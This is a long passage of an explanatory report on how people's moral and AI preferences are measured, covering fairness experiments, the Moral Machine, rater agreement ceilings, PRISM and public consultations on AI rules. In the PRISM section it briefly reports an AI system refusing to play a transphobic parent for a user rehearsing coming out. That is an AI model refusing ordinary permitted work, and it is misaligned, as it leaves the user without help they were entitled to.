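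The differences between countries are clearer. In an earlier comparison of the United States and Norway, Almås and colleagues found similar shares of meritocrats, but more libertarians among Americans and more egalitarians among Norwegians. Early results from the 60 countries showed few meritocrats in China, India and many poorer countries, and the share of meritocrats correlated at 0.62 with the logarithm of national income per person. AlphaGalileo's *Luck or merit?*, a press release for the study's publication in September 2026, says most people in China and India opposed redistributing money won by chance. According to the 2025 paper, countries differ mainly in whether people think inequality caused by luck is fair. It would therefore be a mistake to build an AI system on the assumption that people everywhere think we deserve what we earn but not what we win.

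### What paid choices add, and what small stakes leave out

Andreoni and Miller's experiment measures how much money people will give up for fairness, and how that amount changes when giving costs more or less. Rankings of values leave out this tradeoff. Paying people according to their choices also means that dictators lose money if they pretend to be more generous than they are. Spectators affect real workers' pay, but being fair costs them nothing, so their choices show what they think is right but not how much they would give up for it.

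Still, the sums are small. Andreoni and Miller's students earned $9.60 on average in the first four sessions, and someone who would share ten dollars might not share a year's salary. Giving also depends on who might be watching. In two earlier studies that used a "double-blind" procedure to hide each person's choice even from the experimenters, dictators gave 9% and 15% on average, compared with 23% in Andreoni and Miller's study. Some apparent altruism may be a wish to look good. But people do act on fairness outside the laboratory. Fehr and Wu (2026), in *An agenda for real-world fairness*, point to workers who put in less effort after pay cuts they consider unfair.

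### The Moral Machine and the trolley problem

Researchers can't run a paid experiment on whom to let die, so they have to ask about imaginary cases. For *The Moral Machine experiment*, Awad and colleagues (2018) built a website that showed visitors a self-driving car about to crash and had them choose which of two groups it should spare. The dilemmas varied nine factors, including humans versus pets, more lives versus fewer, passengers versus pedestrians, and young versus old. The site collected 40 million decisions in ten languages from people in 233 countries and territories.

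PBS's *In a crash, should self-driving cars save passengers or pedestrians?* lists three preferences that were close to universal on average: sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Preferences for sparing women or pedestrians were weak. Almost 492,000 respondents gave details such as their age, income and politics, and none of these characteristics reversed any preference. Countries formed three clusters: western (Europe and North America), eastern (East Asian and Middle Eastern countries with Confucian or Islamic backgrounds) and southern (Central and South America). MIT News reports that the southern cluster favored the young more strongly than the eastern cluster did.

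Averages can hide disagreement here too. If 75% of choices in some dilemma spared the young, two randomly chosen respondents would agree only about 63% of the time. The respondents also chose to visit a website about moral dilemmas involving self-driving cars, so the millions of decisions don't make the sample representative.

In *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries by 70,000 participants* (2020), Awad and other colleagues used three versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill several people unless someone sacrifices one. In the first, a switch diverts the trolley onto a track where it kills one person. In the second, the side track loops back, and the trolley stops only because it hits that person. In the third, someone has to push a person off a footbridge into its path. As in the surveys of values, people in every country shared an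 order, finding the switch most acceptable and the push least acceptable, but the share who accepted each sacrifice varied considerably between countries.

Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, object that the Moral Machine made people discriminate. Visitors had to choose between, say, a man and a woman, and could not answer that the car should treat them equally. When Bigman and Gray offered that answer, most people chose it on questions about personal characteristics such as gender and age.

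The Moral Machine team defended its method in a published reply. A forced choice can detect some indifference, because people who don't care about a characteristic should split about evenly on it, so a lopsided result limits how many such people there can be. If 75% of choices spare the young, at most half of the respondents can be choosing at random. But a weaker result could reflect either indifference or disagreement. If 60% of choices spare the young, 60% of the public might firmly favor the young and 40% the old, or 80% might want equal treatment and choose at random while the other 20% always spare the young.

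Someone who wants equal treatment might still lean toward saving the child when forced to pick, yet think that a car manufacturer should never program such a preference. Both answers can be sincere, because one is about a single crash and the other is about a rule for every car. The second seems more relevant to designing a car. But equal treatment doesn't settle whether the car should swerve or stay on course, because people who agree that it should ignore age may disagree about whether it should try to save the most people.

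The dilemmas also leave out most of what makes real decisions hard. Visitors to the Moral Machine knew exactly who would die in each case, and the characters were strangers to them. People arguing about a real car would also disagree about how likely each outcome was. In the dementia example, nobody can be sure how the mother will react to the truth, and the person deciding what to tell her is her own child.

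## How often raters of AI answers agree, and the ceiling this sets

Raters of AI answers compare actual replies, unlike visitors to the Moral Machine, who judged hypothetical crashes. Two raters comparing the same pair of answers usually pick the same one between 60% and 80% of the time. Claims that a chatbot agrees with people as often as people agree with each other tend to rely on rates like this.

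### Published agreement rates

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) gives some of the most detailed early figures. Hired raters compared summaries of Reddit posts and agreed with each other 72% of the time. On one set of comparisons, they agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, while the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time, give or take 4 points. The researchers had kept only raters who agreed with them often enough during training, which may explain the 77%.

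Agreement depended more on how hard the comparison was than on who judged it. Researchers agreed about 65% of the time when both summaries came from the same model, and about 80% when one came from a model and the other from a person. When they discussed the comparisons, they agreed about 95% of the time. This suggests that much of the original disagreement came from oversights, although some researchers may have just gone along with the others.

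OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) introduced InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The contractors whose rankings trained the system agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. A second group, hired without a screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time, so screening doesn't seem to have made raters agree more. Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports about 63% agreement between the company's researchers and its crowdworkers. Anthropic had largely let the crowdworkers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant.

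For *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), 58 people, mostly graduate students, compared answers from six models to a set of 80 questions called MT-Bench. On the first answer in each conversation, two raters agreed 81% of the time excluding ties, and 63% of the time when a tie counted as a third possible verdict, where guessing would give 33%. Both rates come from the same raters, so a human agreement rate means little unless we know how ties were counted.

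More recent agreement rates are similar. *HREF* (2024) collected four ratings of each pair of answers from a pool of 16 screened raters and compared each rater with the others. Agreement averaged 67% and ranged from 59.5% to 74.3% across 11 kinds of task. *TaP* (2025) reports nearly 80% agreement on 300 pairs.

How often raters agree also depends on what they are asked. Crowdworkers in *Safe RLHF* (2023) agreed 61.65% of the time on which answer was better overall, but 69% on which was more helpful and 66.53% on which was safer. Raters agree even more about whether an answer breaks a stated rule. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), pairs of raters gave the same verdict 88.9% of the time.

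A trend is hard to infer from these figures because each rate depends on which answers the researchers compared. On MT-Bench, raters and GPT-4 agreed 70% of the time when two models were about equally good and nearly 100% of the time when one was far better. If chatbots improve until most pairs of answers are close in quality, raters may agree less often even though nobody's preferences have changed.

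### From an agreement rate to a ceiling

Suppose a share p of a population prefers one of two answers, and the rest prefer the other. Two people drawn at random both prefer the first with probability p² and both prefer the second with probability (1 − p)², so

$$\text{agreement} = p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

An AI judge that gives one fixed verdict can do no better than to side with the majority. It then matches a random person with probability

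$$\text{ceiling} = \max(p,\ 1-p)$$

If 75% of people prefer the first of two answers, two people picked at random agree 62.5% of the time, but the best possible judge, which always picks the first answer, agrees with 75% of people. If m is the majority's share, the judge's agreement rate is higher than the rate between two people by (2m − 1)(1 − m). This gap is never negative, and it is largest, at 12.5 percentage points, when m is 75%.

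In the dementia example, all 100 people prefer B (talking around the death) to C (the lie), so agreement and the ceiling are both 100% for that pair. People split 55 to 45 between A (the truth) and B, and also between A and C. For each of these pairs, agreement is 0.55² + 0.45², or 50.5%, and the ceiling is 55%. Averaged over the three pairs, people agree with each other 67% of the time and the best judge agrees with them 70%. If the tester first replaces the individual choices with the majority's choice, the same judge scores 100%.

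This judge reproduces the ranking of the 55 without any special insight into dementia, and any one of those 55 people would also score 70%. The average for people is lower only because it includes the other 45, who each score 63%. An AI system can therefore agree with people more than they agree with each other without judging any better than they do. A judge that gave each verdict as often as the population does would score only 67%, so such a test also penalizes distribution matching.

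Studies often publish an average agreement rate, a, without the split on each comparison. The two formulas still put limits on the ceiling:

$$a \ \le\ \text{ceiling} \ \le\ \frac{1+\sqrt{2a-1}}{2}$$

The ceiling is at its lower limit if every comparison is either unanimous or evenly split, and at its upper limit if every comparison has the same split. The table gives these limits for three studies that also report how often an AI system agreed with the raters.

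| Source | Raters agree with each other | Limits on the ceiling | AI agrees with raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* | 72.6% | 73% to 84% | 72.4% (reward model) |
| *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, without ties | 81% | 81% to 89% | 85% (GPT-4) |
| *EUDAIMONIA* | 88.9% | 89% to 94% | 86.7% (AI judge) |

InstructGPT's reward model could be almost at its ceiling or about 11 points below it, and we can't tell which from the agreement rate. A judge that usually picked the answer most raters preferred would score about as well as GPT-4, which agreed with raters 85% of the time, even though raters agreed with each other only 81% of the time.

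The rule for ties also helped GPT-4. The researchers showed it each pair of answers in both orders and recorded a tie if its verdict changed. The 85% excludes those comparisons, but human raters' votes were not filtered this way. In *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety*, Corrada-Emmanuel (2025) found that GPT-4 recorded only 3 ties in 25 MT-Bench comparisons, while the benchmark's own researchers recorded 10. GPT-4 was right on about 14% of the pairs that human experts considered tied.

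AI systems have the clearest advantage over people where people agree least, as one would expect if the systems tend to give the majority's answer. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) repeated 14 studies in which people had labeled texts, and measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In the seven tasks where people agreed most, alpha averaged 0.61 between people. Between people and the models, excluding the oldest, it ranged from 0.47 to 0.64. In the other seven tasks, alpha averaged 0.28 between people and ranged from 0.29 to 0.44 between people and the same models.

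*HumanAgencyBench* (2025) found a wider gap when 468 people rated 900 chatbot answers. OpenAI's model o3 had an alpha of 0.58 with the average human score, while individual raters had an alpha of only 0.32 with the average of the others. Averaging removes most individual quirks, but each rater's own scores still contain them. A model with fewer quirks would therefore agree with the average more closely than individual raters do, even if its judgment were only ordinary. The researchers also read some of the answers on which o3 and the raters disagreed, and tended to side with o3. This is better evidence than the alphas that o3 judged well, though it rests on the researchers' own opinions.

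Anthropic's reward model shows that a judge can often agree with people and still be wrong. It agreed with Anthropic's researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did, and on a separate set of comparisons it scored 86%, where people averaged 75%. But in one of those comparisons, about how American presidential elections work, it gave a much higher score to a reply with the confident but false claim that there are 270 electors in all than to a better one in which the AI said it didn't know. There are 538 electors, and a candidate needs 270 to win.

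Corrada-Emmanuel points out that if two judges disagree about a question with a correct answer, at least one of them is wrong, but they could both be wrong even if they agree.

### Rater noise and lasting disagreement

So far, the calculations assume that each person always gives the same answer. Suppose instead that everyone holds the same view but picks the wrong button 10% of the time. Two raters then agree 82% of the time, because both answer correctly in 81% of cases (0.9²) and both make a mistake in 1% (0.1²). A population with perfectly steady opinions that split 90 to 10 would also agree 82% of the time. Asking people again would distinguish the two populations, because people in the first would repeat their own answers only 82% of the time, while people in the second always would.

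Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, turn this into a method for measuring noise. They define a person's primary label as the one the person would give most often if they could judge the same item many times without remembering their earlier answers. If f is the chance that any one answer differs from the primary label, two answers from the same person differ when exactly one of them does. For a choice between two options, the share of repeats that differ is

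$$r = 2f(1-f), \qquad\text{so}\qquad f = \frac{1-\sqrt{1-2r}}{2}$$

The 25% inconsistency that Abercrombie and colleagues found gives an f of about 15%. Two raters with identical opinions and this much noise would agree only 75% of the time, which is close to the rates for Reddit summaries and InstructGPT. Raters of AI answers may be more or less consistent than the people in that study. Still, an agreement rate between 70% and 80% is not enough to show that people want different things.

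Noise also limits how well anyone could predict a rater's choices. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants preferred the same reply three days later in 74% of the comparisons where they had first called one reply much better. If every change was a switch to the other reply, the limits given above also apply to a single person's answers, and a model that always predicted each person's usual answer would correctly predict between 74% and 85% of their strong preferences. The study's reward model predicted 72.8% of strong preferences among people it had not trained on, so it may have room to improve by only about 1 point or by as much as 12. These limits are rough because only 46 comparisons were repeated.

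People seem more consistent when they describe answers than when they choose between them. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters scored the similarity of two answers on a five-point scale. When they saw the same pairs again after a long delay and in the opposite order, no score changed by more than one point. A one-point change isn't trivial, but the result suggests that inconsistent choices have more to do with preferences than with careless reading.

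Raters may not notice how unstable their preferences are. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) draws on research into choice blindness, in which people often fail to object when an experimenter secretly swaps their choice for the option they rejected. Raters of AI answers also missed such swaps. Asking raters to confirm their choices is therefore a poor substitute for having them choose again.

### What majority labels do to test scores

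Many tests collect several people's labels for each item but keep only the most common one, which hides disagreement. Gordon and colleagues measured how much this inflates AI systems' scores. Their main dataset has 1.8 million online comments, each labeled as toxic or not by 4 to 10 people. It also contains over 100,000 cases in which someone labeled the same comment twice.

They first estimated f separately for each level of disagreement, because disputed comments are harder to label consistently. For example, among comments that between 55% and 60% of people had called toxic, 29% of repeated labels differed, which gives an f of about 18%.

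They then removed the estimated noise from the split. If a share p of the labels are "toxic", the share of people whose primary label is "toxic" is

$$p^* = \frac{p-f}{1-2f}$$

With an f of 18%, a 60–40 split becomes about 65–35. Finally, they drew new labels from the corrected splits and scored AI systems against those labels. They also scored an imaginary system, the oracle, that always gives the majority label and so gets full marks on an ordinary test.

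| Task | Measure | Oracle, majority labels | Oracle, individuals' primary labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | ROC AUC | 1.0 | 0.73 |
| Credibility of articles | Accuracy | 100% | 62.6% |
| Adult content on web pages | Accuracy | 100% | 79.5% |
| Objects in photographs | Accuracy | 100% | 91.1% |
| Meaning of an ambiguous word | Accuracy | 100% | 99.7% |

ROC AUC is the chance that a system ranks a random toxic comment above a random harmless one, and guessing gives 0.5. A real toxicity classifier's score fell from 0.97 to 0.73, almost exactly the oracle's score. The oracle also identified only 49% of the cases in which a person's primary label was "toxic", because other raters outvoted that person in the remaining 51%.

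Gordon and colleagues call the oracle's scores the highest any classifier could reach. That is true for accuracy, but true for ROC AUC only if the system must answer yes or no. A system that ranked comments by the share of people who find them toxic could get a higher ROC AUC. The size of the drop also depends on how noise is estimated. A second method, which predicts each person's labels from those of similar people, gave the oracle a score of 0.81 instead of 0.73. When the researchers checked their correction against people who had labeled the same comment at least three times, it closed only 27% of the gap in accuracy.

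A majority label also depends on who votes. With three raters drawn from a population split 55 to 45, the larger side wins the vote only 57% of the time, so even a perfect predictor of the population's majority would often be marked wrong. *Jury Learning* (2022) let practitioners choose which groups' views count and in what proportion. The more diverse panels they chose changed 14% of a classifier's decisions.

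### When the ceiling is a fair standard

A ceiling is fair when the system has to give everyone the same verdict, the raters resemble the people it will affect, and the question is what those people prefer. The toxicity classifier meets the first condition, because a website either removes a comment or leaves it up. More training on the same labels would barely raise its score, so its developers would do better to reconsider the task. Gordon and colleagues suggest estimating the ceiling from a small pilot study before collecting a full dataset.

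A score close to the average ceiling can hide serious mistakes. If people are unanimous on 50 of a test's 100 questions and evenly split on the other 50, the ceiling is 75%. Any answer to an evenly split question agrees with half the people, so a system that scores 72% lost all three points on the unanimous questions. It gave an answer everyone rejects on three of those 50. Testers can expose such mistakes by reporting the score on unanimous questions separately.

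Careless raters also lower the ceiling. If people who share a view make mistakes in 20% of their answers instead of 10%, their agreement rate falls from 82% to 68%, and the best possible score against their answers falls from 90% to 80%. A developer could then describe a worse system as close to human performance. When a question has a factual answer, as the one about electors does, the raters' agreement rate is the wrong standard to use.

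Unlike the toxicity classifier, a chatbot can ask the user questions. The 70% ceiling in the dementia example assumes that the chatbot treats all 100 people alike. If it first asked each user whether they could accept telling the mother the truth each time, it could suggest A to the 55 and B to the 45, and everyone would get their first choice.

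## What people want from AI systems, and where their wishes conflict

A choice between two answers shows which one a person prefers, but not what they want from AI systems in general, so researchers have asked people directly. People broadly agree that an AI system should be accurate and helpful, but they disagree about what counts as the truth, how human it should sound and what it should refuse to do. Age, sex and country are poor predictors of which side a person takes.

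### The PRISM dataset

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues asked 1,500 people born in 75 countries what they wanted from AI systems, then recorded what they chose. The participants were English speakers recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. In a survey, they wrote instructions for an ideal AI system and rated the importance of various qualities from 0 to 100. Most then held six conversations with language models: two about anything they liked, two about something that mattered to them and two about a controversial subject. Up to four of 21 models replied to each opening message. Participants rated the replies on a scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect" and continued with the model they rated highest.

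Participants gave factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness average importance ratings between 86 and 89, and most ratings were close to the average. They disagreed much more about whether an AI system needs to share their values. The average rating for this was 54, with a standard deviation of 26. The ratings nearly followed a bell curve, so roughly a third of people gave a rating below 28 or above 80.

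No single model satisfied most people. When American participants saw the most popular model next to three others, they chose it at most 45% of the time, while random picks would have given 25%. The qualities people called important in the survey were only weakly related to the reasons they later gave for their choices.

### What people asked for in their own words

*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) analyzed the instructions that the 1,500 participants wrote. The survey asked for two to five sentences on how an AI system should always behave and what it should avoid, and the answers averaged 40 words. One researcher compared every answer with a list of about 50 values, adapted from Schwartz's theory, and recorded whether the person asked for each value, rejected it or had mixed feelings. The table shows some of the results.

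| What the AI system should do | Asked for it | Mixed | Rejected it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rely on accurate, verifiable facts | 729 | 0 | 0 |
| Be kind and supportive | 348 | 8 | 6 |
| Be useful | 334 | 0 | 0 |
| Be polite | 331 | 4 | 4 |
| Keep people safe | 319 | 10 | 0 |
| Speak and act like a human | 131 | 22 | 76 |
| Enforce norms and guardrails | 106 | 18 | 38 |
| Take positions and influence users | 12 | 5 | 265 |

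Participants asked for truthfulness most often (49%), followed by kindness (23%). These low percentages make people seem to differ more than they do, because someone writing only 40 words puts down whatever comes to mind first. They may leave out politeness, for example, because chatbots are already polite. When asked directly about factual accuracy, the same participants gave it a very high average rating, so most of those who didn't mention truthfulness must have wanted it too.

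People who want the truth from an AI system may still want different things. Most of them used only a word such as "factual" or "accurate". Of those who said more, some wanted the AI system to present every side and let them decide, while others wanted it to rely on experts and reputable sources. A smaller group referred to science, peer review or fact-checking, and some wanted knowledge even if it was unpopular or politically incorrect. Many questions have answers that would satisfy all of these people. But when experts agree and a vocal minority doesn't, an AI system can't both defer to the experts and give each side equal weight. One PRISM participant asked about the safety of COVID vaccines and dismissed the correct answers as propaganda. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale don't count how many people held each view of truth, so we can't tell how common such conflicts would be.

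People who want the truth can also fail to recognize it. In a random sample of 50 conversations, the researchers found 12 replies with factual claims, and nine of these contained an error. In two cases, the user had chosen the reply with the most mistakes.

People disagree more directly about whether AI systems should seem human. Of the 229 people who brought this up, 57% wanted an AI system to seem human, 33% did not, and 10% had mixed feelings. One participant thought that even "a false compassion would go a long way", while another called human-like AI "very creepy". People also disagreed about guardrails, the rules that make an AI system refuse or soften some answers. Of the 162 people who commented on them, 65% were in favor, 23% were against, and 11% had mixed feelings. Supporters wanted to protect users from harm, while opponents complained of censorship. One person wanted to rehearse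 coming out to a transphobic parent, but the AI system refused to play the parent.

These percentages describe only the people who raised the subject. The 76 who rejected human-likeness are 5% of the sample, and the 38 who rejected guardrails are under 3%. People with strong opinions are probably more likely to volunteer them, so the public as a whole may split differently.

Some of the conflict would also disappear if people could choose how their AI system behaves. Participants often wrote conditions into their instructions, for example that an AI system should never sound human "unless otherwise asked". With a rule like that, people who want a warm chatbot and people who want a cold one can use the same product. Letting users choose works less well for guardrails, which are partly meant to block things that users ask for.

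People's choices can be used to check what they wrote. *HumT DumT* (2025) measured how human-like the PRISM replies sounded and found that people preferred slightly less human-like ones. But Kirk and colleagues found that statements such as "As an AI, I don't have personal opinions" lowered a reply's rating. People may dislike both chatbots that pretend to be a friend and repeated reminders that a chatbot isn't one.

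### How far the coding can be trusted

A second researcher independently coded 10% of the answers. The two researchers' agreement, measured with Cohen's kappa and averaged across the values, was 0.49. The formula is

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where p_o is the share of answers on which the coders agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance if each used every code as often as they actually did. As with Krippendorff's alpha, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means chance.

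Suppose two coders each find a particular value in 30 of 150 answers. They would agree on 68% of the answers by chance, mostly because neither would find the value in them. With a kappa of 0.49, they agree on about 84%, but of the 30 answers in which one coder found the value, the other found it in only about 18.

The gap between truthfulness and the other categories is so large that a different coder couldn't easily have reversed it. Smaller gaps, such as the one between usefulness and politeness, mean little. The coders disagreed mainly because each consistently interpreted certain categories, including kindness and customization, differently from the others. Participants also understood the same words differently.

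Longer answers can also change what people appear to want. For Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, a version of its chatbot Claude interviewed 80,508 Claude users in 159 countries and 70 languages in December 2025. Many first talked about productivity but, when asked what they hoped to gain from it, talked about having more time for their families or interests. Short answers may therefore miss goals that people share, as well as different reasons for giving the same answer.

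Claude then assigned each person a single main wish. The most common was doing better work, at only 18.8% of people. Someone who wanted both better work and more free time was counted under only one, so this method also makes people look more different than they are. The participants were all Claude users who volunteered, and the company used its own model to interpret what they said. Still, their most common worry was unreliability, at 26.7%, which fits the demand for truthfulness in PRISM. The same people tended to feel both hope and alarm about AI, rather than dividing into camps.

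### Why raters choose different answers

*Diverging Preferences* examined disagreement in two datasets of ordinary chatbot requests, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Among pairs of answers where at least one rater had more than a slight preference, raters favored different answers on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. The table gives the likely causes of disagreement in the pairs the researchers sampled. One disagreement could have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

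| Likely cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Layout | 20% | 32% |
| Taste in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |
| Whether to comply or refuse | 5% | 4% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |

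Style or an unclear request played a part in over 75% of the disagreements. One user asked a chatbot to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server, a kind of database program. In one answer the chatbot introduced itself as a server, and in the other it displayed a command prompt. Both are reasonable, and another sentence from the user would have shown which one they wanted. Disagreements about length are real differences in preference, but they are easy to resolve because nobody is worse off if someone else gets a shorter answer.

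Disagreements over refusals can be harder to resolve. When a user asked for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet, one answer said there were none and the other began to list some. Knowing more about the user wouldn't settle whether hitting a pet is acceptable.

How often value disputes occur depends on what people ask about, as the difference between the two datasets suggests, so we can't conclude that they are rare in general. PRISM steered people toward controversial subjects, so its disagreements probably involve values more often. The models in PRISM also had instructions to stay within 50 words, which removed much of the variation in length, the most common cause of disagreement in the table.

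The causes assigned to these disagreements are also partly guesswork. When three of the researchers labeled the same new examples, their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.59 and 0.58. The researchers conclude that most disagreements reflect individual preferences, not mistakes. But finding a difference that could explain why two raters disagreed doesn't show that either would make the same choice again.

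### Preferences that the available answers hide

People can only choose among the answers they see. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) compared what people want with what language models usually offer. The study surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, in local languages. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday requests and chose among four answers to each. The researchers had edited three to express different values, and the fourth was a language model's default answer. For instance, one answer to someone struggling with a loss might offer comfort through faith, and another might say that healing takes time.

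Most of the requests contrasted values on one of two dimensions that political scientists derived from the World Values Survey. The first runs from traditional and religious values to secular ones, and the second from economic and physical security to self-expression. A choice at the secular or self-expression end scored 1, a balanced choice 0.5, and one at the other end 0. In all five countries, people's average scores clustered around the middle, but many people fell into each of the four combinations of values.

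Some of this spread is probably noise. If the requests were divided evenly between the two dimensions, each score depends on only about seven choices. Someone who picked at random among the three edited answers would have a one in four chance of scoring below 0.3 or above 0.7 and so appearing to have firm values.

The researchers then had 21 language models answer the same requests. In English, nearly all the models' scores were on the secular and self-expression side. Forty-one percent of people scored at least as high as the lowest model score on both dimensions, while the other 59% were more traditional, or more concerned with security, than any of the models. The 41% is less striking given that only about 35% of people would have scored 0.5 or more on both dimensions if everyone had picked at random.

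The evidence that the models offer a narrow range of answers is stronger. When a model wrote four separate answers to a request, the set included a traditional answer only 15% of the time on average, and a security-minded one 30% of the time. Asking for four answers "that represent diverse values" raised these figures to 60% and 53%.

A narrow choice of answers can make people seem to agree. If raters in the dementia example saw only B (talking around the death) and C (the lie), they would agree 100% of the time, and their ratings would hide the fact that 55 of them preferred A (the truth).

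PRISM's answers came from 21 models but were still too similar for training to reveal a preference for particular values. Zhang and colleagues relabeled its comparisons as if every rater had preferred, say, the more traditional answer, and trained new models on the result. The new models beat the originals at expressing the chosen value only about half the time, which is about what chance would produce. With answers written to represent diverse values, most training methods raised this to between 70% and 90%.

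Models' answers also vary by language. They leaned less toward secular and self-expression values in French, Italian and Portuguese than in English, and some gave more traditional and security-minded answers in Hindi. Because PRISM was restricted to English, it limited both who could take part and which answers they could choose from.

### Group and individual differences

The spread within all five countries fits the finding from value surveys that most variation lies between people in the same country. Age, sex and politics could still matter more than nationality. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) had 23,404 people in the US and UK talk to two models at once about a subject of their choice and compare them. Across 28 models, a model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political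 groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. One model from the French company Mistral ranked second among British people aged 18 to 34 and tenth among those aged 55 and over.

Rankings can change a lot when opinions differ only a little. Suppose 50 of the people in the dementia example are young and 50 are old, and that 32 of the young and 23 of the old prefer A to B. The young would rank A first and the old B, but age would account for only about 3% of the variance in their choices. Two people in the same age group would agree 52% of the time, and a young person and an old person would agree 49% of the time.

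In PRISM's model rankings, one model was seven places higher among participants in Africa than overall, and another was seven places lower among those in Asia. But rankings also varied considerably between random samples of 100 people, so some of these regional differences may be due to chance. When people with different backgrounds asked PRISM's models nearly the same question, such as whether God exists, they still differed in which answers they liked.

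Other evidence suggests that individual differences matter more than group differences. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) trained language models to predict how particular people would label texts in five tasks. Training with demographic details improved the predictions, but mainly because the models learned the habits of individual raters rather than patterns shared by a group. *HumT DumT* found no significant differences by race, gender or age in how human-like people wanted the PRISM replies to be. Anthropic surveyed Americans about AI's benefits, risks and oversight, and found that answers to most questions did not differ strongly by party, region or education.

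What the PRISM participants wrote did differ between some groups. Men were about 12 percentage points less likely than others to ask for kindness, and people with graduate degrees were about 11 points more likely to ask for truthfulness. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale call this analysis exploratory, and tested so many combinations of values and characteristics that some differences would appear by chance.

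Online samples may also make groups look too similar. Compared with 70-year-olds who avoid computers, those who take part in paid studies on Prolific are probably more like young internet users, so the true difference between age groups could be larger than these studies suggest.

Group differences can also depend on the subject and on combinations of characteristics. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023) analyzed ratings of 1,340 conversations in which people tried to provoke unsafe answers from a chatbot. Between 60 and 104 people from the US and India rated each conversation. Race, gender and age affected the ratings in combination, and the effects varied with how harmful the conversation was. A panel with the right numbers of women and of each ethnic group could still miss a view common only among, say, older women of one ethnicity. The *DICES Dataset* (2023) keeps the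 spread of safety ratings within each demographic group, so researchers can look for such patterns instead of working from a single majority label.

A person's group is therefore a poor substitute for their own opinion. In the dementia example, a chatbot that gave everyone answer A would match the preferences of 55 people. A chatbot that used people's ages to give A to the young and B to the old would match only 59.

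Developers still need to include different groups when they ask people what they want. Kirk and colleagues simulated panels of PRISM participants choosing one model for everyone. All-male panels tended to choose models that suited other people less well. Compared with representative panels, panels of 100 white Americans tended to choose models that suited non-white participants less well. But their choices also tended to suit the American sample as a whole slightly better, so a developer who looked only at the average would have preferred the all-white panels.

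## Public consultation and group discussion

The people in these studies answered alone and mostly judged particular replies. Developers can also ask the public which rules an AI system should follow, or have people discuss a question to see whether their views move closer together. Organisers of both kinds of exercise tend to report broad agreement. Some of that agreement is real, but some comes from how the organisers choose which statements to keep. People who accept the same rule may also disagree about what it requires.

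### OpenAI's consultation on its Model Spec

OpenAI publishes a description of how its models should behave, called the Model Spec. For *Collective alignment* (2025), it asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to rank answers to requests where the ideal behaviour is debatable. About a third lived in the United States, and everyone had to be able to read English. Each person ranked four answers to each of between 5 and 20 requests. Three of the answers represented different opinions about the best reply, and the fourth was an ordinary answer from the model GPT-4o.

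The participants didn't read the Model Spec. To compare their rankings with it, OpenAI gave the document to a reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking, and had it rank the same answers. On average, participants agreed with this "Model Spec Ranker" about 80% of the time. This figure measures how often people agreed with one AI system's reading of the document, not how often they agreed with each other. OpenAI notes that the Spec leaves room for interpretation and that the ranker's earlier training on human preferences probably influenced it. A model that has learned what people like might often agree with them even without the Spec. Having the same model rank the answers without the document would show how much the document contributed.

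We can still use the 80% to estimate how often participants agreed with each other. Suppose it is the share of pairs of answers that a participant and the ranker put in the same order. The highest agreement any ranker could reach on these pairs must then have been at least 80%, so two participants would have agreed on at least 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%, of them. That is within the usual range for raters of AI answers, even though OpenAI had picked contentious requests.

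Participants and the ranker differed most over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI used these disagreements to propose changes to the Spec. A researcher drafted some after reading the participants' explanations, and a reasoning model drafted others, keeping those that brought the ranker closer to the participants. Some proposals only clarified the Spec's wording, while others changed a principle. OpenAI adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest.

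OpenAI's reviewers also considered risks that participants had not been asked to weigh, such as possible large-scale political manipulation under a more permissive rule. Participants judged erotic content, for example, without considering how to protect children. This is a reasonable ground for not strictly following the rankings, but it also means that the company made the final decision. OpenAI acknowledges that it never asked participants whether the final proposals matched what they meant. It concentrated on preferences that many participants shared and deferred research on disagreements where no single default would satisfy everyone.

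### Selecting statements that most people accept

In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) let the public write a constitution, the list of principles a model uses to judge answers in a training method called Constitutional AI. A sample of 1,002 American adults proposed principles on Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on one another's statements. They submitted 1,127 statements, and the researchers kept 275 after removing duplicates, nonsense, offensive remarks and requests that a constitution couldn't fulfil. Participants cast an average of 34 votes each.

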